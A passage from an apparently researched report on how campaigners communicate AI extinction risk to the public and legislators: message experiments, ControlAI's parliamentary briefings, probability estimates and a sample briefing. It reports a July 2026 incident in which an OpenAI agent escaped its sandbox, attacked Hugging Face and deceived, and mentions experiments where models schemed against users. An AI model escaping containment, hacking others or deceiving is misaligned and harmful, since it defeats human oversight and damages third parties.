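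The governor vetoed the bill, and a friend of Soares who helped to draft it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares admits that its failure fits both explanations. His main evidence is the praise the book received before publication, including strong endorsements from five of the seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached. These endorsements show that some serious people will publicly support a blunt warning, but they are little evidence about the public. Most of the elected officials and AI workers they approached declined to comment.

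Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, thinks both sides worry too much about persuasion. He argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of the extinction risk or of what it would take to prevent it. If he is right, choosing between two good messages matters less than reaching more people with either one.

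The dispute also depends on which laws would follow. Voters worried about jobs and children might be satisfied with retraining schemes and age limits on chatbots, neither of which would stop a company from building a system it can't control. But people with different worries can back the same demand. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a declaration on AI policy that called for keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. Its supporters included labour unions, a conservative think tank, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing broadcaster Glenn Beck, though the signatories did not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

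### What a MaxDiff ranking can show

The best-known evidence for leading with jobs and children is a message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last.

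The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most compelling and the least compelling. A simple way to score a message is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,540 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). A message picked as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 500 times would score about 0.20.

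When asked to rate each message from 1 to 7, some people give everything a 6, which makes the messages hard to tell apart. MaxDiff forces them to choose between messages. It is also a cheap way to reduce 18 drafts to four or five.

But the ranking can't show how much any message changes people's views or behavior. People had to pick one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" message in every question, so the scores of the 18 messages must average zero. The ranking could be the same whether all of the messages were superb or none of them persuaded anyone. Even a message that finished last could double the number of people who sign a petition. Measuring such an effect would require a control group, which this test didn't have.

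MaxDiff also relies on people knowing what would influence them. The academics who tried to forecast the results of the global climate trial predicted the tree-planting results badly, and there is little reason to think that people predict their own actions much better.

Comparisons between themes are also less certain than comparisons between single messages, because each theme's average depends on three sentences. One unpopular message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt reality, greatly lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero. Badly chosen wording could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way. The moderate score for weapons of mass destruction suggests that people don't reject every message about mass death. They may find it easier to imagine a terrorist using AI than an AI system acting by itself.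 Age also mattered a little, since people between 18 and 24 ranked existential risk fourth out of six.

The researchers' focus groups give a reason to be careful with the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### A randomised test of messages about jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, to test whether warnings about jobs lead to political action. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A control group of 3,304 read no statement, and the others each read one of three statements about automation and AI by an invented politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised new jobs and support for the technology.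 In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions, whose texts matched the three statements. The table shows how each statement changed these figures, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any of the petitions |
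|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement therefore raised demand for action without detectably making people more willing to take part. The groups were large enough to detect a change of about 3.5 points in willingness to sign, so a smaller gain remains possible. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but only the other two statements had this effect, and few campaigners for safeguards would use them. The balanced statement also did these campaigners little harm, because it reduced signatures almost entirely for the optimistic petition.

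About 43% of all participants said they would sign the petition, but only around 3% then clicked through to Change.org and did so. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on which policies people wanted. Much had happened in between, including an American presidential election and the collapse of the German government.

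This experiment tested only economic messages, so it can't show whether warnings about extinction or children would have done better. It also took place two years ago, when far fewer people had seen AI change their own work. Still, the theme that won the MaxDiff ranking has not yet been shown to get people to act.

### Whether one warning crowds out another

Some people who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms, object to talk of extinction because they think it distracts the public from those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with about 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic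 risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about the immediate harms throughout.

This is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because the experiments were large and randomised and tested the objection directly. It also counts against the idea that people can't take in a message about extinction, since the headlines raised concern about it. It doesn't show that the headlines made anyone act, and it doesn't settle whether politicians or journalists get distracted, since they have limited time for AI and may have to choose between the two subjects.

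The crowding out may work in the other direction. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that studies framing, advises communicators to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, participants who had thought AI might one day take over seemed reassured when they heard that it has no consciousness. FrameWorks recommends the definition partly for this reason. It argues that when existential fears are less prominent, people can think about how companies and governments use AI and how biased data harm poor and minority communities.

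The advice suits that purpose, and the FrameWorks Institute did test it. In one survey experiment, explaining that people are involved at every stage of AI development reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4–6% compared with a control group. But every message in these experiments was about bias, so the results can't show which message about catastrophic risk works best. The data are also older than the publication date suggests, because the institute surveyed the 7,867 participants between July 2022 and March 2023. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period.

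The reassurance is also questionable. A program does not need to be conscious to break into a computer or help someone make a poison, so AI's lack of awareness is not a reason to stop worrying. A communicator who knows this and still uses the definition to calm people down would struggle to pass the test for honest emphasis. "AI finds patterns in data" is also an incomplete description of systems that now write software and carry out long tasks by themselves.

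### Reading packets, victims and a book talk

Longer warnings about catastrophe have also changed some opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 815 Americans who were paid to read packets of articles between January and May 2026. The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views. Some people read that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to people's views, so campaigners can probably avoid saying that a model "wants" or "thinks" something without making their message less persuasive.

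A separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that safety testing works. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. The data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change for views of AI's effect on society, and about 37 times better for confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had changed.

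Only the first of these results is solid. The researchers compared the Doomsday readers' answers with their earlier answers instead of with a control group's. They also asked different questions about safety testing and loss of control before and after the reading, so some of the change on safety testing may reflect the new questions. They excluded people who did badly on a reading test, so the results describe careful readers, and most of a campaign's audience will not read carefully.

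Stories about a single victim have raised concern about AI risks slightly more than stories that give statistics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study, led by Tabi Ward, of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read one short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics. Both versions made people more concerned, but the single-victim version raised concern by 0.06 more on the researchers' scale. This is in line with the small identifiable victim effect in research on charity appeals.

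The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, an event that has not happened. Campaigners can therefore illustrate a future danger with a story about one person, but they should say clearly that the victim is imaginary. The researchers think stories about single victims worked because they were more vivid. That is plausible, but they did not randomise vividness separately, so the explanation has the same weakness as the gateway model in climate research.

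The only direct measurement of the blunt approach is much weaker. Greg Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments to him for 35, and the audience then asked questions. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

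The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. The median jumped because people chose from wide ranges, so a few changes near the middle could move it by 20 points. The study had no control group or later survey, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with a frightening title. The comparison leaves out half of the roughly 180 attendees. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, and his audience knew which answer he would prefer.

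Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These groups are too small to prove much, but the pattern is what we would expect if Alfour is right, since an argument should have most effect on people who haven't heard it before.

### Company leaders and the Hugging Face incident

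Campaigners often cite warnings from the heads of AI companies that the technology could be catastrophic. These leaders seem to be speaking against their own interests, but listeners may suspect them of advertising how powerful their products are, or of wanting rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the American research firm held with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July 2026 and again in August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives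 did not.

Details of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, became public between the two rounds. According to Engagious, an OpenAI model escaped from its "sandbox" (a closed testing environment), hacked others and engaged in deception.

Engagious replaced the company leaders' warnings with an account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to the firm, the new script had a sizable persuasive effect, and people no longer dismissed the future risks as fearmongering.

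This might happen because people have to trust a speaker's reasoning when the warning is about something that has never occurred, while an incident gives them an example to remember. Citing such an incident could also resolve the dispute over whether to talk about concrete harms or extinction, because it is concrete and concerns the danger that Soares wants to talk about.

But the focus groups can't show how much of the change was due to the incident, because Engagious rewrote other parts of the script as well.

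| Part of the script | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to take catastrophe seriously | Warnings from company leaders | The Hugging Face incident |
| What AI does to people | It makes them dumber | It is dehumanising |
| Likeness to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |

Admitting that the danger sounds like a film may by itself have made some listeners less sceptical. News coverage of AI also changed between July and August, and focus groups are small enough for a few talkative participants to sway the rest. The firm's summary gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. Researchers could separate these explanations with a randomised experiment, giving several thousand people the same script with the incident, the leaders' warnings or neither added.

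Campaigners also need to describe such an incident accurately. Words like "escaped" may lead listeners to picture a machine that wanted to be free, so a careful campaigner would say what the model had been told to do, which safeguards were on, and what damage resulted.

In July, participants supported six policies, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This result may matter more than the change in August. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. A campaign for one of these measures may therefore not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely. It would still have to make people care enough about the measure for it to influence their votes, and focus groups can't test whether it would.

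### Blunt warnings and exaggeration

Soares asks people to say what they believe, whereas some other campaigners want them to exaggerate. These campaigners think the title of his book could have put extinction on the front pages, and that the movement lost this momentum by adding caveats and describing scenarios in which everything turns out well. They propose to shock people first with simple, overstated claims, and to introduce the complications once the public is paying attention.

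They are right that few people will read ten pages of careful argument, and that a string of caveats can make a serious warning sound unimportant. But there is no good evidence that hedging made the movement lose momentum. Most books get less attention a few months after publication, and nobody can observe what would have happened if every expert had endorsed the book's title without reservation.

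The available experiments suggest that exaggeration would gain little. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 2.7 points more than the balanced one, but two months later neither statement had a detectable effect. In the British chatbot experiment, a model that researchers told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Neither experiment tested overstated claims about extinction or could measure the attention a shocking claim attracts, which is the benefit these campaigners care about most.

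The plan leaves people with a false belief. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares cite, the median answer for the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5% and the mean was 16%. A reader who thinks death is certain has a very different view of the risk from most of those researchers, and may decide that there is no point in doing anything. When campaigners introduce the complications in the second stage, their audience will learn that the campaigners knew about them all along. Opponents will point this out too, as Schneider's critics did for decades over a remark about "scary scenarios".

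A scientist can be blunt without exaggerating. If she thinks the risk is 5%, she can say, "I think there is a one in twenty chance that this technology will kill everyone." That sentence is short, frightening and true to her opinion. She would be exaggerating if she said that everyone will die. Soares is not exaggerating if he believes his title, but he would give listeners a fairer idea of the risk by adding that many experts put it far lower.

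Messages about everyday harms can also exaggerate. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harms regardless of how common those harms are, while acknowledging that such stories lead people to overestimate the harms. A true account of a child's suicide can thus leave parents with a false idea of the danger, unless the campaigner also says how rare such cases are or that nobody knows. If campaigners talk about jobs but mainly fear extinction, their audience may feel used on discovering the real motive. Campaigners can avoid this by mentioning both. The script that did well for Engagious in August began with jobs, children and privacy, then openly addressed catastrophe.

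Online campaigns usually count views, which don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a month-long camp in July 2026 where nearly 60 people had to post a short video every day. MIRI paid part of the cost, and one organiser hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising would. The organisers told participants that they didn't have to mention AI, but the message that AI will kill everyone kept recurring, and the reporter never saw a video arguing against it. Most of the videos did not spread widely. One that did, with more than six million views, corrected a false claim about how much water data centres use.

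## Briefing governments about AI risk

A legislature has few enough members for campaigners to meet each one, which they couldn't do with every voter. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has been meeting legislators individually in Britain since late 2024. Judging what its meetings achieved requires some idea of what officials thought before anyone briefed them.

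### What officials knew and wanted

The best baseline for officials' views on AI is now several years old. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
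| Think the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who think so | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who think so | 43% | 68% |
| Expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |

Of the respondents, 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years. Democrats and Republicans expected similar harms, such as more surveillance and misinformation, but differed more over what to do about them. A legislator may therefore accept a warning about AI but still reject the law proposed in response.

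Support for regulation rose by 18 points in a year. A campaign that had briefed these officials between the two surveys could easily have claimed credit for the rise.

Newer surveys of legislators are small. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll that 40 Ohio legislators answered in March 2026. Of these, 38% were undecided about whether government should use AI more. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI, compared with 28% of Republicans, but the percentages suggest that only about 15 Democrats replied. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states to study whether AI was becoming a partisan issue after early policymaking had looked bipartisan.

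### Inside a ControlAI briefing

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the campaign's first months. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 British politicians for ControlAI, usually with a colleague. Slightly over a third were members of the House of Commons (MPs), about as many sat in the unelected House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

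A briefing lasted about 45 minutes and drew on the following material:

- a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, with its list of signatories, who include Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies
- an explanation that developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and so don't fully understand how they work
- experiments in which AI models schemed against their users, and newspaper articles that the politician could keep
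- a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 79% of Britons supported creating an AI regulator
- a comparison with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them

The briefers then asked each politician to sign a public statement, and about one in three did. The statement repeats the 2023 warning, adds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

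García Martínez opens with the signatories because a politician has no reason to take a stranger's word that AI could kill everyone. This fits research finding that legislators rely heavily on people they already trust. If someone objects that company heads warn about AI to advertise their products, she replies that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, give the same warning.

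The approach has a weakness under the test for honest emphasis. A politician who reads the 2023 statement directly above a demand for binding regulation may conclude that all the signatories support the demand, but the statement doesn't call for any law. It also doesn't say how likely extinction is. The briefers could add that signing the statement doesn't mean supporting the demand, and that some prominent AI scientists consider the danger remote.

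### What changed after 140 briefings

By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to politicians and 14 to staff alone. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one politician interrupted her to ask what to do about the problem, and that she has since mentioned possible next steps much earlier. The fear-appeal experiments give some support to this change.

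She had expected meetings to differ by party, but they depended more on the politician's background, such as whether they had studied computing or worked on environmental agreements. She advises briefers to admit when a question is outside their expertise and to say how certain they are, since Parliament is full of people who sound confident.

She reports that staff and MPs who saw an early draft of the statement told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 politicians later did. The advisers were wrong, but this doesn't show that the word helped, because ControlAI never offered a milder statement to a comparable group. A milder one might have attracted more signatures, or a similar number from people who then felt no urgency.

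The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and politicians found it less risky to join a list with familiar names on it.

### The campaign in the United States

ControlAI reports that it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. It asks them for a global ban on developing superintelligence and declines to support measures that don't address extinction, such as a moratorium on data centres. Most of these meetings were with staff. According to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza, the campaign had met only 18 members in person after about nine months, along with staff at more than 90 offices. This makes the American total hard to compare with the British one, though it needn't be a failure, because aides often handle the subject for their member.

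ControlAI also provides a tool for writing to representatives. Andrea (2026) counts more than 160,000 messages up to January from over 30,000 people in the two countries, or about five each. lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails in Britain produced between five and ten signatures. The briefings produced far more signatures per contact, though an email costs the campaign almost nothing.

### From signatures to bills

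The British campaign has gone further along the ladder of outcomes than most message tests can measure.

| Stage | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Meetings | More than 160 by May 2026 |
| Public support | 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, 93 of them from Westminster |
| Debate | Two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026 |
| Amendment | In March 2026, MPs proposed a power to shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency |
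| Bill | In September 2026, an MP introduced a ban on superintelligence |

ControlAI was involved in some of these events. Hansard (2026) records that Lord Hunt, who opened the January debate on an international moratorium, thanked the group for its support. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the September bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Sobel had drafted the March amendment with the group's input. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment could have been the first law anywhere to define superintelligence.

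But none of this had changed the law. The amendment had 11 co-sponsors in a House of 650, and MPs had not yet considered it when lgonza's assessment appeared in May. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, so it was not proposed by the government, and such bills very rarely pass, according to Out-Law. The campaign had also mostly met politicians outside the government. In the five quarters to the end of 2025, lgonza counted 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one between ministers and ControlAI.

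### What the assessment can't show

The assessment is the most detailed outside account of the campaign, but it isn't independent. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on the draft. The authors disclose all this and list the limitations of their analysis.

One paper compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 signatures a year with roughly three staff working on Parliament, or 31 per person. Zero Hour, a climate campaign with a similar structure, gained about 45 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, gained 87 in its first year, with famous supporters and a sympathetic press. ControlAI's speed is impressive, particularly as it started with no contacts in Parliament. However, the campaigns asked for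 very different things, and the paper relied on its authors' own judgment of how demanding each request was. The Big Ask, a climate campaign that began in 2005, got 412 MPs to sign a much less demanding parliamentary motion and helped to bring about the Climate Change Act of 2008.

About 48.5% of the politicians who had not already signed did so after a meeting. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more worried than those who ignore the invitation, so the briefings may have persuaded far fewer than half of them. Suppose 150 accept and 75 sign. If 60 of the 75 would have signed after a one-paragraph email, the meetings persuaded only 15. Neither ControlAI nor lgonza reports how many of those who declined a meeting would have signed.

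Events may also have influenced politicians. García Martínez herself points to sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. The other debate in January 2026 began with a question from Lord Fairfax. According to Hansard, he quoted a warning by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control. He might have asked a similar question even if ControlAI had never existed.

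The paper responds that Britain, where ControlAI had worked longest, is the only country where so many legislators have publicly acknowledged the extinction risk. This is a fair argument for crediting the group with the signatures, since legislators needed a statement to sign. It is a weaker argument for crediting the group with changes in beliefs or policy, because Britain also hosted the first international AI safety summit, in 2023, and has a government institute that tests AI models.

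ControlAI could answer much of this cheaply. It can't meet everyone at once, so it could randomly choose which politicians to invite in spring and which in autumn, and compare the two groups in summer. The outcome should be something both groups could do without ControlAI's help, such as asking a parliamentary question about AI safety. The comparison should include everyone invited, whether or not they accepted, as in the Brazilian trial with mayors. Colleagues talk to one another, which would make any effect harder to detect, but the comparison would still be more informative than a conversion rate.

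### The expert assessment as a second channel

Governments can also ask scientists to review the evidence together. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit, is the main example. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. The writers summarise published research, and a panel nominated by some 30 governments and several international bodies comments on drafts.

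Like the IPCC's climate reports, the AI report reviews existing studies and describes policy options without recommending any. But governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line, which is slow and makes the result hard for them to disown later. The AI report's writers have the final say over their text, so they can work faster, but no government has committed itself to their conclusions.

The 2025 edition openly reported that experts disagree about the danger of people losing control of AI. Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest probability but deserves attention because it would be so serious. A legislator can't tell from this how many experts hold each view. The wording also leaves readers to guess the probabilities, a problem familiar from the IPCC's "very likely".

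There is some evidence that politicians use the report. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited it in a speech in Munich and said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. García Martínez quotes the speech to parliamentarians. An expert report can therefore give campaigners material that politicians trust more than a campaigner's words. But Kyle's department had supported the report's production, and we can't tell from one citation whether the report changed his mind or gave him a respectable source for what he already thought.

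Individual researchers brief legislators too. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes a July briefing at which its researchers told MPs that Britain can't count on continued access to the most advanced AI. A parliamentary committee published much the same warning the next day. The timing doesn't show that the briefing influenced the committee, because a committee report takes more than a day to write.

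### Presenting probabilities that differ widely

Legislators are likely to ask how probable a catastrophe is. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers described earlier, the median estimate for extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

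The estimates also depend on wording. The median in the 2023 survey was 5% when researchers were asked about extinction or a similar disaster from AI for any reason, but 10% when other researchers were asked about such a disaster caused specifically by a failure to control AI. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because it covers only some of the same disasters. These numbers are therefore a rough measure of how worried experts are, and nobody can check them against past cases as hydrologists check flood forecasts.

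A campaigner will be tempted to quote only the 16%, and a company's lobbyist only the 0.38%. Averaging them would hide the disagreement, which a legislator needs to know about. A briefer can instead give two or three estimates, say who made each one and when, and then ask whether the choice of estimate changes the decision. Suppose a law would reduce the risk by a tenth in a country of 70 million people:

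expected deaths prevented = 70,000,000 × probability of extinction × 0.1

The result is 26,600 at a probability of 0.38%, 210,000 at 3% and 350,000 at 5%. A cheap reporting requirement could be worthwhile on all three estimates. The case for a permanent ban that also meant giving up new medicines would depend much more on which estimate is right. The figure of a tenth for the law's effect is invented, and a legislator should question a law's assumed effect as closely as the probability.

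### What happened in Congress after the incidents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent gave campaigners a real event to talk about. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act within days. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack in September. That month, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune negotiated over a safety bill, largely because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning about extinction. OpenAI itself was urging Congress to pass a safety law.

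In a letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups cited the summer's incidents and asked the Senate for binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and protection for stronger state laws.

The legislators agreed that something was wrong but not on a remedy. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Senator John Kennedy wanted a kill switch that companies would control, and thought any broader bill impossible before the November elections (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Casar and Sanders proposed a much more drastic bill (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), which would permanently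 ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). By 29 September the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled, and Cruz said a committee could not take up the bill until after the elections (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

LaCasse reports that California did enact two laws, one on independent assessment of advanced models and one on a register of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, well before the Hugging Face attack, so the texts were ready when attention peaked. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, although the bills might have passed without the attack. California's governing party also didn't need a bipartisan deal two months before an election.

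### A one-page briefing

The outline below is for a meeting about a hypothetical bill that would require developers to report certain AI incidents. Nobody has tested the outline as a whole, and most of the findings it draws on come from other subjects.

| Part | Text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "Should companies have to tell the government within 72 hours if an AI system gets out of its test environment?" | Practitioners' judgement: begin with something the legislator can act on |
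| Speaker | "I work for a group that supports this bill." | Finding: advocacy costs more trust when it surprises people |
| Event | "In July 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of its test area and attacked another company. OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice." | Weak finding: focus groups responded better to a script with this incident, but other parts of the script had changed too |
| Limits | "The attack doesn't show that AI will cause a far larger disaster." | Ethical judgement: the test for honest emphasis |
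| Probability | "In 2023 the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. In a 2022 tournament, skilled forecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Nobody can check either figure against past cases." | Finding: numerical ranges cost less trust than vague admissions of doubt, though most tests concerned present facts |
| Remedy | "Officials could warn other companies sooner. The bill would not stop an AI system from getting out." | Finding: fear appeals work better with a remedy, though the tests concerned personal risks |
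| Objection | "Reports could help attackers, so officials would keep them confidential at first." | Finding: a good opposing argument can cancel a frame, so the legislator should hear the reply early |
| Next step | "Could you ask the minister how the government learned of the July attack? Our engineer can answer technical questions." | Practitioners' judgement; fact sheets that named a researcher also led to meetings, but that result had no control group |

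García Martínez recommends trying new arguments on staff first, because they ask more questions than politicians do and admit more readily what they don't understand.
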